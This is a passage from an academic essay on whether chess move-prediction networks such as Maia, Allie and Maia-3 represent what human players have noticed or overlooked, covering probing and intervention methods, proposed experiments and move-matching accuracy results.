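Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), propose four standards for a language model's beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Two of these need adjusting for beliefs that the network attributes to a player. Accuracy then means matching what the player thinks, even where the player is wrong. Coherence applies within the player's view, so the network should not represent White as both unaware of an attack and trying to escape it.

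A network may meet such standards in some positions but not in others. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) says a system understands a property of its target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to the target in a stable way and supports reliable predictions. He argues that deep networks often achieve this only in fragments, each reliable in its own area. A chess network might have one variable for overlooked diagonals and an unrelated one for overlooked knight forks.

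### Three tests and their interventions

The separation test checks whether a probe reads the player's view of the position or only the true position. A probe that reads only the true position can still score well. Suppose players face an attack on the queen in 100 of 1,000 positions and miss it in 75. A probe that detects only whether an attack exists, and labels every attacked player as having missed it, will be right in 975 cases. In a sample of attacked positions where half the players noticed, it will be right only half the time. The test therefore needs cases in which players view the same position differently, and false alarms, in which a player fears an attack that isn't there. In the matching intervention, researchers change the variable for the player's view and leave the network's information about the board alone. The network's prediction of the player's move should change, but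 its predictions about an opponent who sees the whole position correctly should not.

The shared-cause test checks whether one internal variable drives several different predictions about the same player. Researchers make a single change to the variable and look at every prediction. If the network uses separate links, a change that affects the predicted move may leave the predicted thinking time unchanged. Researchers can also hold the variable fixed and see whether the correlation between the predictions disappears, as it does in Sober's example.

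The transfer test checks whether a variable found in familiar situations still predicts the player correctly in new ones. The probe and the network must stay frozen, because a subject can quickly learn a new rule during a test, as the chimpanzees in the bag experiment show. In the matching intervention, researchers set the variable to a value taken from the familiar situations and check whether the predictions in the new situation change in the right way. A goggles test for a network would be an especially demanding transfer test, in which no player had ever acted in connection with the cue.

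### A case in language models

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash, Natalie Shapira and colleagues carried out interventions of this kind on the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They gave it short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds. Some stories stated whether one character could see what the other was doing. If the first character couldn't see this, the right answer was that the first character doesn't know what the other's container holds.

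They found that the model tags each character, object and drink with a marker for its order in the story, and stores the markers for things that belong together in one place. To answer a question, it uses the markers for the character and the object to find the right drink and then retrieves the word for it. When the story says that one character can see the other, the model creates another marker and uses it to add the second character's actions to what the first one knows. The researchers copied activations from one story into another, and the model's answers changed as this account predicted. In particular, changing the information about who could see whom changed the model's answers about what a character believed.

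This is good evidence for separation, since the attributed belief can differ from the facts of the story and the model uses it to answer. It is weaker evidence on the other two tests. The stories follow a simple pattern and make it explicit who can see what. The questions are about beliefs, so the result doesn't show that the same variable would drive predictions about what a character does next or how long the character hesitates. A chess network also isn't told what a player has noticed, so it would have to infer this from the player's behaviour.

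### An experiment for a game network

Nothing on a chessboard is hidden, so a researcher first needs a way to control what players know. An online version of chess could give each player a separate screen and sometimes show a harmless move in place of the opponent's actual last move. Players would agree to this in advance but wouldn't know when it would happen.

Return to the position in which White's queen stands on g4. Black may play the pawn from d7 to d6, which uncovers the bishop's attack, or from a7 to a6, which does not. White's screen may show either move, and when it shows the first, it also highlights the line from the bishop to the queen. This gives four kinds of game:

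| Black's real move | What White's screen shows | Is the queen attacked? | What White thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| d7 to d6 | d7 to d6, highlighted | Yes | Attacked |
| d7 to d6 | a7 to a6 | Yes | Safe |
| a7 to a6 | d7 to d6, highlighted | No | Attacked |
| a7 to a6 | a7 to a6 | No | Safe |

Black always sees the true board. A substitution lasts for two of White's turns. Black, also a weak player, sometimes fails to take the queen, and White then has another turn with the queen still under attack.

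The researchers train a network on many such games, from many positions, and on a much larger number of ordinary games. For each turn, the network receives the true board, the earlier moves, both ratings, the clock times and a record of what each screen showed. It learns to predict the next move and how long the player will think. To make the shared-cause test more demanding, they train the thinking-time output only on ordinary games, so the network cannot learn a direct link from the substituted screens to thinking time.

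Next, the experimenters train a probe to detect when a player has missed an attack. They use only games in which the attack is real, matched in pairs with the same board, ratings and clock times but different screens, so knowing the true position doesn't help tell the two games in a pair apart. They then apply the probe to the false alarms, where it should not detect a missed attack. A second probe, for whether the player thinks the queen is attacked, should give the same reading on the false alarms as on the highlighted games with a real attack.

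The transfer test uses ordinary games, in which White's screen shows the true move without a highlight, so White can see the attack on the queen but may overlook it. After some of these games, the researchers ask White whether Black could have taken the queen, and they never train the network on the answers. If the probe detects what White overlooked, its readings should predict the answers better than White's rating and clock times do. If it detects only what White's screen showed, its readings should indicate that White knew about the attack in all of these games.

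The interventions give numerical predictions. In an ordinary game, the network gives the bishop move 60%, as in the earlier example. If the researchers set the variable to "missed", that figure should rise to about 80%, the rate among players who have missed the attack. If they set it to "noticed", it should fall to about zero. Suppose they set it to "missed" in an ordinary game and then look at the network's other predictions as well. Four accounts of the variable lead to different patterns:

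| What the variable stands for | White plays the bishop move | White's thinking time | White leaves the queen there next turn | Black takes the queen | White misses unrelated threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What White has overlooked | More likely | Changes to that of unaware players | More likely | No change | No change |
| A direct link to the next move | More likely | No change | No change | No change | No change |
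| The network's own information about the attack | More likely | Changes to that of unaware players | More likely | Less likely | No change |
| White's general carelessness | More likely | Changes to that of unaware players | More likely | No change | More likely |

The second-last column distinguishes a belief about White from the network's own information about the board. If the intervention has removed the network's information about the attack, the network should also stop predicting that Black will capture. The last column distinguishes a state, overlooking this attack, from a trait such as carelessness, which would make White overlook other things too.

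Research on people suggests a further control. Heyes describes a task in which adults counted dots on the walls of a pictured room. They were slower when a figure in the room could see fewer dots than they could, which looked like evidence that they were tracking the figure's view. Replacing the figure with an arrow had just as strong an effect, so the figure may only have directed their attention to one side. In the chess experiment, some of the White players could be programs that read the true board and ignore the screen, and the network could learn which players these are. If it still predicts that such a program will overlook the attack when the screen hides it, the variable tracks the screen rather than what the player knows.

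Researchers could add a goggles test by giving the screens coloured borders. They would first train the network to reconstruct images of screens, with no players involved, to teach it that a red border means a substituted move and a blue border a true one. They would then put a red border on White's screen for the first time, without the usual record of what the screen showed. This meets both of Povinelli and Vonk's conditions. A network that has only learned how people behave with substituted screens would have no basis for treating the red-bordered screen as one of them.

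Any of these results could mislead if the probe is poor. A flexible enough probe can learn a pattern that the network itself does not represent, so researchers should also test it with shuffled labels, on an untrained network, and on the raw input. They should keep all games by the same player, and all copies of the same position, in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe may score well by identifying the player or the position. An intervention can also push activations to values that never occur naturally, where a change in output means little. Copying activations from a matched game reduces this risk, and researchers can make changes of the same size in random directions to measure how much any disturbance would affect the output.

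### Results that would stay ambiguous

If the probe works but the intervention has no effect, the network may contain the information without using it. There may also be a second copy elsewhere, or the probe may have found something that only correlates with the variable the network uses. Researchers could look for other copies and change them all together, but each extra change makes it harder to tell what the intervention did.

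The predicted reply for Black could also be misleading, because many chess networks encode the board from the point of view of the player to move. If the variable means "the player to move has overlooked this attack", leaving it switched on for Black's turn would make the network predict that Black will overlook the capture. This would look as if the network had lost its own information about the attack. A separate probe for whether the attack exists would help distinguish the two explanations.

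Thinking time alone is an uncertain sign of whether a player has noticed a threat. A player who sees that the queen is in danger may stop to think or may move it at once, and one who hasn't noticed may spend a long time planning their own attack. The prediction is therefore only that the intervention will make the network's forecast match its forecast for unaware players, whether that is a longer or shorter time.

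The network might also pass every test with substituted screens but fail in ordinary games. It would then have a variable for what a player's screen showed, much like the line of sight in Lurz's account of the apes. With that variable it could predict the moves of a player who could not have known a fact, but not those of a player who had the fact in view and missed it. If the network succeeded with diagonals and failed with knight forks, the result would fit Freeborn's picture of understanding in fragments and would support a claim about diagonals only.

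If one variable passed all three tests, in both ordinary and altered games, someone could still raise Andrews's objection by calling it "readiness to respond to the attack" and describing it without mentioning the mind. As with the two-plan player, behaviour alone does not settle which name is right. But this variable would differ between players who face the same board, match what they later say they saw, and change the predictions of their moves and thinking time together. It would therefore function as a representation of what the player has overlooked, which is what a mental-state model requires.

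## How well networks predict human moves, and what accuracy shows

Nobody has yet run the experiment with substituted screens. Researchers have mostly tested chess networks in a simpler way, by measuring how often the person played the move that the network rated most likely. This move-matching accuracy rose from about 52% in 2020 to about 57% in 2026. Better models of players' thinking could explain the rise, but a network can also gain accuracy by learning more about chess itself or about the habits that players of a given rating share.

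### From Maia to Maia-3

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine Maia networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in the same band. Its input was the current position and the 12 half-moves (moves by one player) before it. They tested the networks on 10,000 new games from each band, leaving out the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

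Each Maia network was most accurate for players rated near those it was trained on, with peak accuracies between 50.8% and 52.9%. Versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, that could look only a limited number of moves ahead matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and all of them predicted strong players better than weak ones. Even the Maia networks trained on players rated 1100 and 1900 choose the same move in 65% of positions.

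Engines such as AlphaZero choose moves by tree search, playing out possible continuations and comparing where they lead. Maia doesn't search, and when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added ten playouts per move, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. The position with White's queen on g4 suggests why. A short search shows that the black bishop can take the queen, so a network that searched would tend to reject the bishop move that six in ten players choose. People do look ahead, as the four-in-a-row experiments indicate, but they overlook things, and a search that doesn't overlook the same things finds threats that the player missed.

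Search can help predict the moves of very strong players. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built Allie, a network that processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes words. Adding a search that ran longer in positions where people think longer raised overall accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%, with the improvement at ratings of about 2300 and above. This may be because strong players overlook less, so a search resembles their thinking more closely, or because the network alone is too weak at tactics to match them.

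Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with one that takes the current position and both players' ratings as input. Tang and colleagues report an accuracy of 53.25% on their own test set, against 51.39% for the best of the original networks they tested. Maia-2 was also much more consistent across ratings. The probability that players find the correct move should rise steadily as they get better. Maia-2's predictions followed this pattern in 27% of sampled positions, compared with only 1% for the original networks.

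Maia-3 uses the Chessformer architecture, which treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit of input and adjusts the links between squares to suit the position. It receives both ratings, the current position and the seven positions before it. Monroe and colleagues compared it with earlier systems on 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game:

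| Network | Parameters | Sees earlier moves? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 92 million in total | See below | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | Yes | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | Yes | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | Yes | 55.4% |
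| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | Yes | 57.1% |

Monroe and colleagues list the original Maia as having no access to earlier moves, which conflicts with McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's description of its design, so it is unclear whether the 51.6% comes from a version that could see earlier moves. GPT-3.5 is a general language model that OpenAI did not design to play chess.

Two systems from 2026 have since reached similar accuracy on newer games. *ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) returned to separate networks for each rating band and reached 56.2% on 4.8 million positions from April 2026, where Maia-2 scored 52.6%. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) added clock information to the Chessformer design. Its largest network scored 57.9% under Maia-3's testing rules, compared with 57.5% for Maia-3.

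Part of the progress since Maia-2 must come from changes in architecture, training, or both, rather than from more information about the player. Monroe and colleagues also trained a version of the smallest Maia-3 without earlier positions, and its accuracy was 54.0%. This version used the same kinds of information as Maia-2 and had fewer than a quarter of the parameters, yet it was two percentage points more accurate.

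### What the score can hide

Move-matching accuracy depends only on the move a network ranks first. In the queen position, where about six players in ten choose the bishop move, a network that gives that move a 60% probability and one that gives it 90% are equally accurate, though only the first matches how often people play it. A network could also learn something real about a player's state and lower the bishop move from 60% to 52% for a player who seems alert, but its accuracy wouldn't improve because the bishop move would still rank first.

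The score also has a ceiling, which depends on what the network is given. With only the position and the rating, no predictor can do better than 60% here, however well it understands chess. In the earlier example, 75% of such players have missed the attack on the queen, and 80% of those play the bishop move. Assume that everyone who has seen the attack retreats the queen to g3. A predictor that knew which players had seen it would be right this often:

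0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.85

Reading this one mental state perfectly would therefore add 25 points in this position. It would add nothing in many other positions, because there is no threat to overlook or every player makes the same move.

Monroe and colleagues use the same idea to explain how accuracy varies with rating. They suggest that weak players' moves are simple but inconsistent, so a more powerful network soon has little left to learn from them. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves are harder to work out. This fits their finding that a larger network improves prediction several times more for strong players than for weak ones. In Johnson's tests, the largest Maia-3 predicted 51.4% of moves by players rated below 1000 and 61.9% of moves by players rated above 2200.

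### What earlier moves add

If the ceiling comes partly from hidden states, evidence about those states, such as earlier moves, should raise it. Suppose Black's pawn had reached d6 a turn earlier, and White had replied by developing a knight. White would already have left the queen under attack once, probably because White hadn't seen the threat. The board doesn't show when the pawn moved, but a network given the earlier moves could infer the oversight, or learn directly that players who leave a piece under attack for one turn often leave it there for another.

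Every published comparison finds some benefit from giving a network the game's history. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gained about 3 points by giving Maia the previous 12 half-moves. Adding seven earlier positions took the smallest Maia-3 from 54.0% to 55.4%, but extending the history to 31 positions brought no further improvement. The gain shrank steadily as players' ratings rose. Monroe and colleagues think history helps because it gives the network information about the player, which would matter most where play is least consistent.

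Tarun Kumar S (2026) reports a larger effect in *Otter*. Otter is a network for rapid games, which last longer than blitz games, and its input can include the last 20 moves and the clock. The paper compares three versions on the same 1.1 million positions. The version with only the position and the ratings scored 47.61%. Adding the earlier moves raised this by 5.24 points to 52.85%, and adding the clock raised it another 2.38 points to 55.23%. Unlike in Maia-3, the benefit from earlier moves was almost the same at every rating, between 5.0 and 5.4 points.

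Tarun Kumar S concludes that the main limitation of earlier networks is their reliance on the current position alone. The evidence for this is weak because Otter's accuracy without move history was so low. Maia-2 also receives only the position and the ratings, yet its published accuracy of 53.25% is higher than Otter's with move history. The two figures come from different test sets, but the 5.6-point gap between Maia-2 and the position-only Otter suggests that Otter failed to use much of the information on the board. Move history may have made up for some of that. The most recent moves show which piece has just moved and where a recapture is likely, and a better network might infer much of this from the position.

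The opening results support the same conclusion. In the first ten half-moves, the full version of Otter beat the position-only version by 12.63 points, which Tarun Kumar S takes as a sign that it recognises players' styles and favourite openings. But so early in a game, the position reveals nearly all the moves that led to it, apart from their order, so the list of moves adds little information about the player. It may just make memorised openings easier for the network to look up. The tests used for the Maia networks exclude these half-moves.

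A network may even need the move history for reasons unrelated to the player. Li and Jiang (2026) point out in *Tracking vs. Deciding* that a network trained only on move sequences has to learn to reconstruct the board from the moves before it can choose a move. Allie works from such sequences, so its high accuracy does not show how much it learns about players from their earlier moves.

### The clock, thinking time and resignation

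The clock provides a different kind of evidence. A player with three seconds left has little time to check for threats, whatever their rating. The Maia networks cannot learn this, because their training data leaves out the moves in each game after a player first drops below 30 seconds.

Dziwniel and Lu tested how much clock information helps predict moves by training two networks of 23 million parameters on the same positions for the same number of steps. One received the time limit, both players' remaining time and the speed of recent moves, while the other received constant values in their place. Clock information raised accuracy by only 0.73 percentage points overall, but by 2.45 points when the player had less than 5% of the starting time left. The gain grew steadily as time ran down and was larger for stronger players. Dziwniel and Lu suggest that strong players respond to the clock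 more systematically.

Time inputs had a clearer effect on the networks' mistakes than on their accuracy. Dziwniel and Lu drew moves at random from each network's probabilities and scored them with Stockfish. In positions where players had under 5% of their time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the network with time inputs on 11.4%, and the network without them on 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the first network the same positions and changed only its time inputs, to those of an unhurried player, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%.

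This result also corrects Tarun Kumar S's claim that Otter underpredicts blunders because rare moves have little weight in training. Choosing the top-ranked move makes any network underpredict blunders, even when its probabilities are exactly right. If a player has a 12% chance of a particular blunder and an 88% chance of a sensible move, the sensible move always ranks first. Sampling from the probabilities would produce the blunder 12% of the time.

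Johnson found a similar response in ChessMimic. Cutting the player's clock from 120 seconds to one second lowered the average probability of the top-ranked move from 0.55 to 0.47 and shifted probability towards worse moves. The expected loss per move, measured by Stockfish, rose from 0.88 to 1.16 pawns. The top-ranked move changed in only 16% to 21% of positions, so move-matching accuracy would miss much of the effect. Johnson did not train a version without the clock, so the experiment shows how ChessMimic uses the clock but not how much the clock improves its accuracy.

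None of this requires a mental-state model. The clock is a visible cue, like the closed door in the chimpanzee experiments, and a network could link low time directly to a wider spread of moves. It could also derive the wider spread by representing the player as searching less or checking fewer threats. Changing the clock input cannot show which method the network uses, because its predictions would change either way.

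Predictions of other behaviour are more useful here, because the shared-cause test needs more than one kind of prediction about a player. Allie predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Its predicted thinking times correlated at 0.70 with the real times. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where people did, and in 0.1% of the positions where people played on.

Players resign when they think the game is lost, but Allie could predict most resignations without modelling what the player thinks, using only the player's rating and how bad the position really is. This is because Zhang and colleagues counted Allie as resigning only if its own forecast of the result was also close to certain defeat. If a player is lost but has not noticed, a network that models the player's view should predict that the player will carry on, even where it predicts that others of the same rating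 would resign. These cases are the informative ones, but the overall figures do not isolate them.

Predictions of thinking time have a similar problem. Dziwniel and Lu's network predicts a separate thinking time for each possible move, such as a short one for an obvious recapture and a long one for a risky sacrifice. For the move the person actually played, its average error was 2.33 seconds. Without the part of the prediction that depends on the move, the error rose to 3.75 seconds. The choice of move and the time spent on it are clearly related, but the network is built to connect them, so their agreement does not show that a common variable lies behind both. Much of the accuracy also comes from clock information. In severe time trouble, people took 1.2 seconds on average. The network with clock information predicted 1.3 seconds, and the one without it predicted 3.1.

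Scores also depend heavily on how researchers set up the output. ChessMimic receives the clock as input, but its predicted thinking times had a correlation of only 0.41 with the real times, well below Allie's. Johnson gives two reasons, neither of which concerns how well the network models the player. ChessMimic sorts times into 30 categories while Allie predicts a number of seconds, and each ChessMimic network learns from a narrow band of ratings.

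### Plans, tiredness, style or habit

Tarun Kumar S mentions momentum, fatigue and habit as reasons earlier moves should matter, and Monroe and colleagues mention plans. The gains should appear in different places depending on which explanation is right.

Nearly all the benefit of including past moves comes from recent ones. Maia-3 gains nothing from going back more than seven positions, and Otter's accuracy fell by only 1.2 points when Tarun Kumar S cut its record from 20 moves to five. This suggests that plans aren't the main reason past moves help. If they were, much earlier moves should help too, at least where the plan isn't yet visible on the board. Short plans of two or three moves could still contribute, but so could simple reactions to the opponent's last move.

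Tiredness is a poor explanation for Otter's results, because Otter gained most in the first ten half-moves of a game, when a player is unlikely to be tired. To study tiredness properly, a researcher would need to know how many games the player had already played that day. With only the moves and clock from one game, the researcher cannot tell a tired player from a careless or hurried one.

Style is a more plausible source, because people differ in ways that a network can learn. *Matilda* summarises earlier work in which training Maia further on one person's games raised its accuracy at predicting that person's moves by 4 to 5 points. This took at least 5,000 games, and with about 1,000 the unmodified Maia was often better. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang et al., 2026) needed only 20 games per player, because it started from a network that had already learned other people's styles. The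 last few moves of one game contain far less information than 20 games, but they could still separate an aggressive player from a cautious one, as in the two-plan example. Because style is a trait, a network could use that evidence without tracking any change in what the player believes.

Researchers could test the role of style by letting a network learn a player's habits from other games, then measuring again how much recent moves improve its predictions. The improvement should be much smaller if recent moves mainly reveal style, but most of it should remain if they reveal what the player is currently planning or overlooking. Researchers could also take two games that reached the same position by different move orders and swap their histories. This would leave the board unchanged, much as Dziwniel and Lu changed the clock but not the board.

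Predicting moves from habit requires the simplest kind of model. The n-gram models described earlier represent neither the board nor the player, but they still predict some moves. The same project used the first 16 half-moves of a game to guess which of seven skill groups the player belonged to. It was right up to 31.7% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing. Move sequences therefore carry information about skill that even a predictor unable to represent threats can use. Stored sequences help little with new positions after the opening, but the more general patterns that the Maia networks use there could still be habits.

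Researchers can also test whether a network has learned people's known weaknesses. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) paired a Maia network trained on games by 1900-rated players with a version of Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, that was trained only by self-play. The two were about equally strong. Against a weakened Stockfish, Maia scored 40% alone and Leela 35%, counting a draw as half a win. When a third network selected which of the two would move in each position, the pair scored 54%. Maia and Leela evidently make mistakes in different positions, so Maia's errors reflect more than a general lack of strength.

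Shoresh and Loewenstein also tested Maia for biases that others had documented in human players. Maia showed some of them, but no aversion to backward moves. Such an aversion could help explain why players lose the queen in the example, since retreating it to g3 is a backward move. Maia may have failed to learn this bias, or players rated about 1900 may rarely show it in their games. The biases that did appear don't establish whether Maia represents the lapses of attention behind human choices, because a network trained on human moves will copy how often people choose each kind of move either way.

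### Networks against cognitive models

Cognitive models start with an explicit account of how people think, but comparing their accuracy with that of networks does not necessarily show which kind of model is right. In the four-in-a-row comparison by Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, the plain network was about seven percentage points more accurate than the planning model, although only the planning model explicitly includes oversights. The network typically assigned a probability of about 15% to the move the person made, compared with 11% for the planning model.

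The network's higher accuracy shows that the planning model was missing something systematic about human play. It does not show that people don't plan, or that the network represents them as planning. Move accuracy also does not count the planning model's predictions of thinking time and eye movements.

Giving a learning algorithm the features that experts use to describe play can also improve accuracy. Skidanov and colleagues did this in their 2025 work on a behaviour-based representation of chess, and reported a 25% improvement in predicting the moves of intermediate players, mainly in the opening. This suggests that human concepts help when data or computing power is limited. But a feature such as a standard plan in an opening describes the game, so a predictor can use it without representing whether a particular player has that plan in mind.

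Psychologists and economists have made the same comparison in matrix games, where two people choose at the same time and a table gives the payoffs. These games are useful because a good choice often depends on what the other person will do. Suppose Ann and Ben play this game once:

| | Ben plays left | Ben plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays top | Ann 9, Ben 2 | Ann 1, Ben 5 |
| Ann plays bottom | Ann 4, Ben 3 | Ann 4, Ben 4 |

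Level-k theory describes people by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, so Ann at level 1 plays top, which gives her 5 on average against 4 for bottom. A level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 player. Right is better for Ben whatever Ann does, so Ann at level 2 expects him to play right, and she plays bottom to get 4 instead of 1. Level 2 is a small mental-state model because it derives Ann's choice from what she believes Ben will do.

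Say that 70% of people in Ann's position play top and 30% play bottom. Level-k theory can explain this by assuming that 30% of them reason at level 2. But those 30% might just be cautious. The worst result from bottom is 4 and the worst from top is 1, and someone can see that without thinking about Ben. Both explanations predict Ann's choices equally well.

A second game can separate the two theories of Ann. It keeps her payoffs the same but swaps Ben's two payoffs in each row, so left is now always better for him. A level-2 Ann expects Ben to play left and switches to top, while a cautious Ann still plays bottom. This transfer test works because the new game changes what Ann should believe about Ben's move without changing her own payoffs.

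Jason Hartford, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown trained a network on games of this kind in *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior* (2016). The network took the two players' payoffs as input and could include extra layers that compute replies to an opponent's predicted choice, as in level-k reasoning. It predicted people's choices better than the best earlier model, which relied on features designed by experts. This success does not count against level-k theory, because the extra layers can express that kind of reasoning, but their presence does not prove that a trained network uses them that way.

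For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2025), Jian-Qiao Zhu, Joshua Peterson, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Griffiths collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 computer-generated games. A neural network again predicted the choices better than the leading theories, so the theories were missing regular patterns in human behaviour. The researchers then changed the network step by step into an interpretable model. It kept the idea that players reason about each other, but let the quality of that reasoning vary with the complexity of the game. This variation also helped explain how long people took to decide.

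Researchers in that study used the network to measure how much there was to explain, and the interpretable model to explain it. The network's accuracy alone could not have provided that explanation. To predict both of Ann's games correctly, a network has to use Ben's payoffs, but it could do this by learning how the full set of payoffs relates to Ann's choice, without working out Ben's choice as a separate step. To test whether it does work out Ben's choice, a researcher would have to look for an internal forecast of that choice, change it, and see whether the prediction for Ann changes as level-2 reasoning implies.

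Chess networks raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. A network that represents what White has overlooked may still predict moves less accurately than one that is better at tactics, because most moves depend on tactics and only some depend on an oversight. The more accurate network may not represent any player's view of the board. Accuracy is more useful for choosing which positions to examine. The best ones to start with are those where a network given the earlier moves predicts clearly better than a matched network without them, and where those moves suggest that the player has missed something. If either network tracks what players overlook, a probe is most likely to find it in the network's activations in those positions.

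## Skill and blind spots inside chess networks

Researchers have used probes to find roughly how strong a player is from inside a chess network. They have also asked whether a network that predicts a weak player's blunder still represents the threat that makes the move a blunder. No one has yet trained a probe to read what the player has noticed, but these experiments show what such a probe would have to add.

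### An estimate of the player's skill

The first demonstration came from Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. Karvonen trained two small language models on transcripts of 16 million Lichess games, only to predict the next character in text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models received no board, rules or ratings. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, still learned to produce legal moves 99.8% of the time. All 100 of the games that Karvonen sampled had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying stored games.

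Linear probes on this model identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for the same network with random weights. Karvonen then chose a piece that the model was about to move, removed it from the real board, and erased it from the model's activations. Erasing it from the activations raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on the new board from 40.5% to 92.0%. The model therefore has first-order beliefs about where the pieces are and uses them to choose moves.

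The players' ratings are a latent variable because the transcripts never state them, but knowing them helps to predict the moves. Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's exact rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Even the untrained network's probe had a fairly small error because most of the games came from players rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range is usually close.

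Karvonen therefore had the probe sort players into two groups, those rated below 1550 and those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the trained model and 69.3% on the untrained one, a 21-point difference that came from training. The untrained network can do better than chance because random weights still preserve some information about the text, and move sequences alone reveal something about a player's strength, as the n-gram models showed.

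To find out whether the model uses this estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The result is a vector v that points from weak play towards strong play. Adding a multiple of it to the activations x gives:

x′ = x + αv

Karvonen made this change at several layers and for every character of the transcript. In each condition, the model played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300. In half of the conditions, each game began with 20 random moves. The win rates below count a draw as half a win.

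| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen's blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model* attributes the fall from 69.6% to 16.7% to the model's task, which is to continue the transcript rather than to win. A game that opens with 20 random moves looks like a game between very weak players, so an accurate continuation would contain more weak moves. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the skill vector counteracts that classification, so the model predicts stronger moves. This explains the fall better than the idea that the model had learned only superficial patterns and could not handle unfamiliar positions.

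The vector restored only about half of the lost performance (26.5 of 52.9 points). The rest of the loss may be due to positions that were too unfamiliar, or to the crudeness of adding one fixed vector everywhere, and Karvonen could not tell which. Steering the model to imitate stronger players produced only a small gain in normal games because the model could not even match the average player in its training games, who was rated 1690.

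This is good evidence that a network can infer a fact about the players that is never stated. The result also passes a version of the transfer test, since a vector taken from the middle of ordinary games also worked from the first move and after random openings. But skill is a trait that stays the same during a game, even though the model's estimate of it can change as more moves come in. Adding the same vector throughout a game produces stronger play from beginning to end, whereas a representation of White's failure to see the attack on g4 would have to switch on and off during the game.

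It is also unclear whether the estimate reflects White's skill specifically. Karvonen labelled each game with White's rating, but as Tang and colleagues note, games between evenly matched players vastly outnumber the rest. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the overall standard of play. Games in which White is rated 1200 and Black 2100 would help test this, because a probe for White's skill should give a low reading even when Black plays well.

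### Does the network still encode the threat?

Maia-2 receives both players' ratings as input, so it does not need to estimate skill. Researchers can keep the board fixed, change only the rating, and see how the network's activations change. Jiao and colleagues did this to find out where its predicted blunders come from. In the running example, they would check whether Maia-2's activations still represent the attack on the queen when it is given a rating of 1100 for White and predicts the bishop move.

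Two hypotheses could explain why the moves a network predicts for low-rated players fail to address threats. The encoding hypothesis is that the network represents threats less reliably at low ratings, so the predicted moves lack that information. The use hypothesis is that the network represents threats equally well at every rating, but they have less influence on the predicted move when the rating is low.

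To measure encoding, the researchers needed facts with clear answers, so they wrote rules for 172 of them. Single squares account for 128 of the rules. One type is true if the piece on the square belongs to the player to move and has more attackers than defenders. The queen on g4 has one attacker, the bishop on c8, and no defenders, so the rule for g4 is true. Four rules cover danger to the king and whether either side can capture the other's queen. The remaining 40 cover forks, pins and features such as open files. A program can check each rule from the current board without searching ahead, and the answers do not depend on the player's rating.

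The rules are simpler than a player's idea of a threat. If White defended the queen by pushing a pawn to h3, the queen would have one attacker and one defender, and the rule for g4 would become false even though White would still lose a queen for a bishop. The separate rule about capturing the queen would remain true, so the set of rules covers this case, but there is no such rule for rooks or knights.

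The choice of positions also matters. Jiao and colleagues ran Maia-2 on each candidate position at all 11 of its rating levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They kept the 2.28 million positions where its top-ranked move was wrong at low ratings but was the best move from some higher rating upwards. From these, they kept the 1.15 million where the move predicted at the lowest rating was a blunder that lowered the player's winning chances by more than 10 percentage points. In 93.6% of these positions, the move predicted at the low rating failed to deal with at least one of the 172 facts that the move predicted at the high rating did deal with.

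Positions like these are not typical. Tang and colleagues found such a clean switch in only about 22% of positions, even without requiring a blunder. A blunder is seldom the most popular move, but Jiao and colleagues selected positions where Maia-2 predicts that it is. Because these predicted blunders need not be moves that anyone played, the study compares the network with itself at different ratings.

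They trained a separate probe for each fact and rating, using equal numbers of positions where the fact was true and where it was false, so guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first of Maia-2's two transformer blocks and 95.9% after the second. For a typical fact, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings.

Training a separate probe for each rating could hide differences in how the network stores the same fact at each one. Jiao and colleagues therefore tested each probe on activations from the other ratings, without retraining it. Probes trained at the highest rating were about 93% accurate at the lowest, and probes trained at the lowest were 94% to 95% accurate at the highest. The stored form changes slightly with rating, but a single probe works at every rating, so the encoding hypothesis is wrong for these facts.

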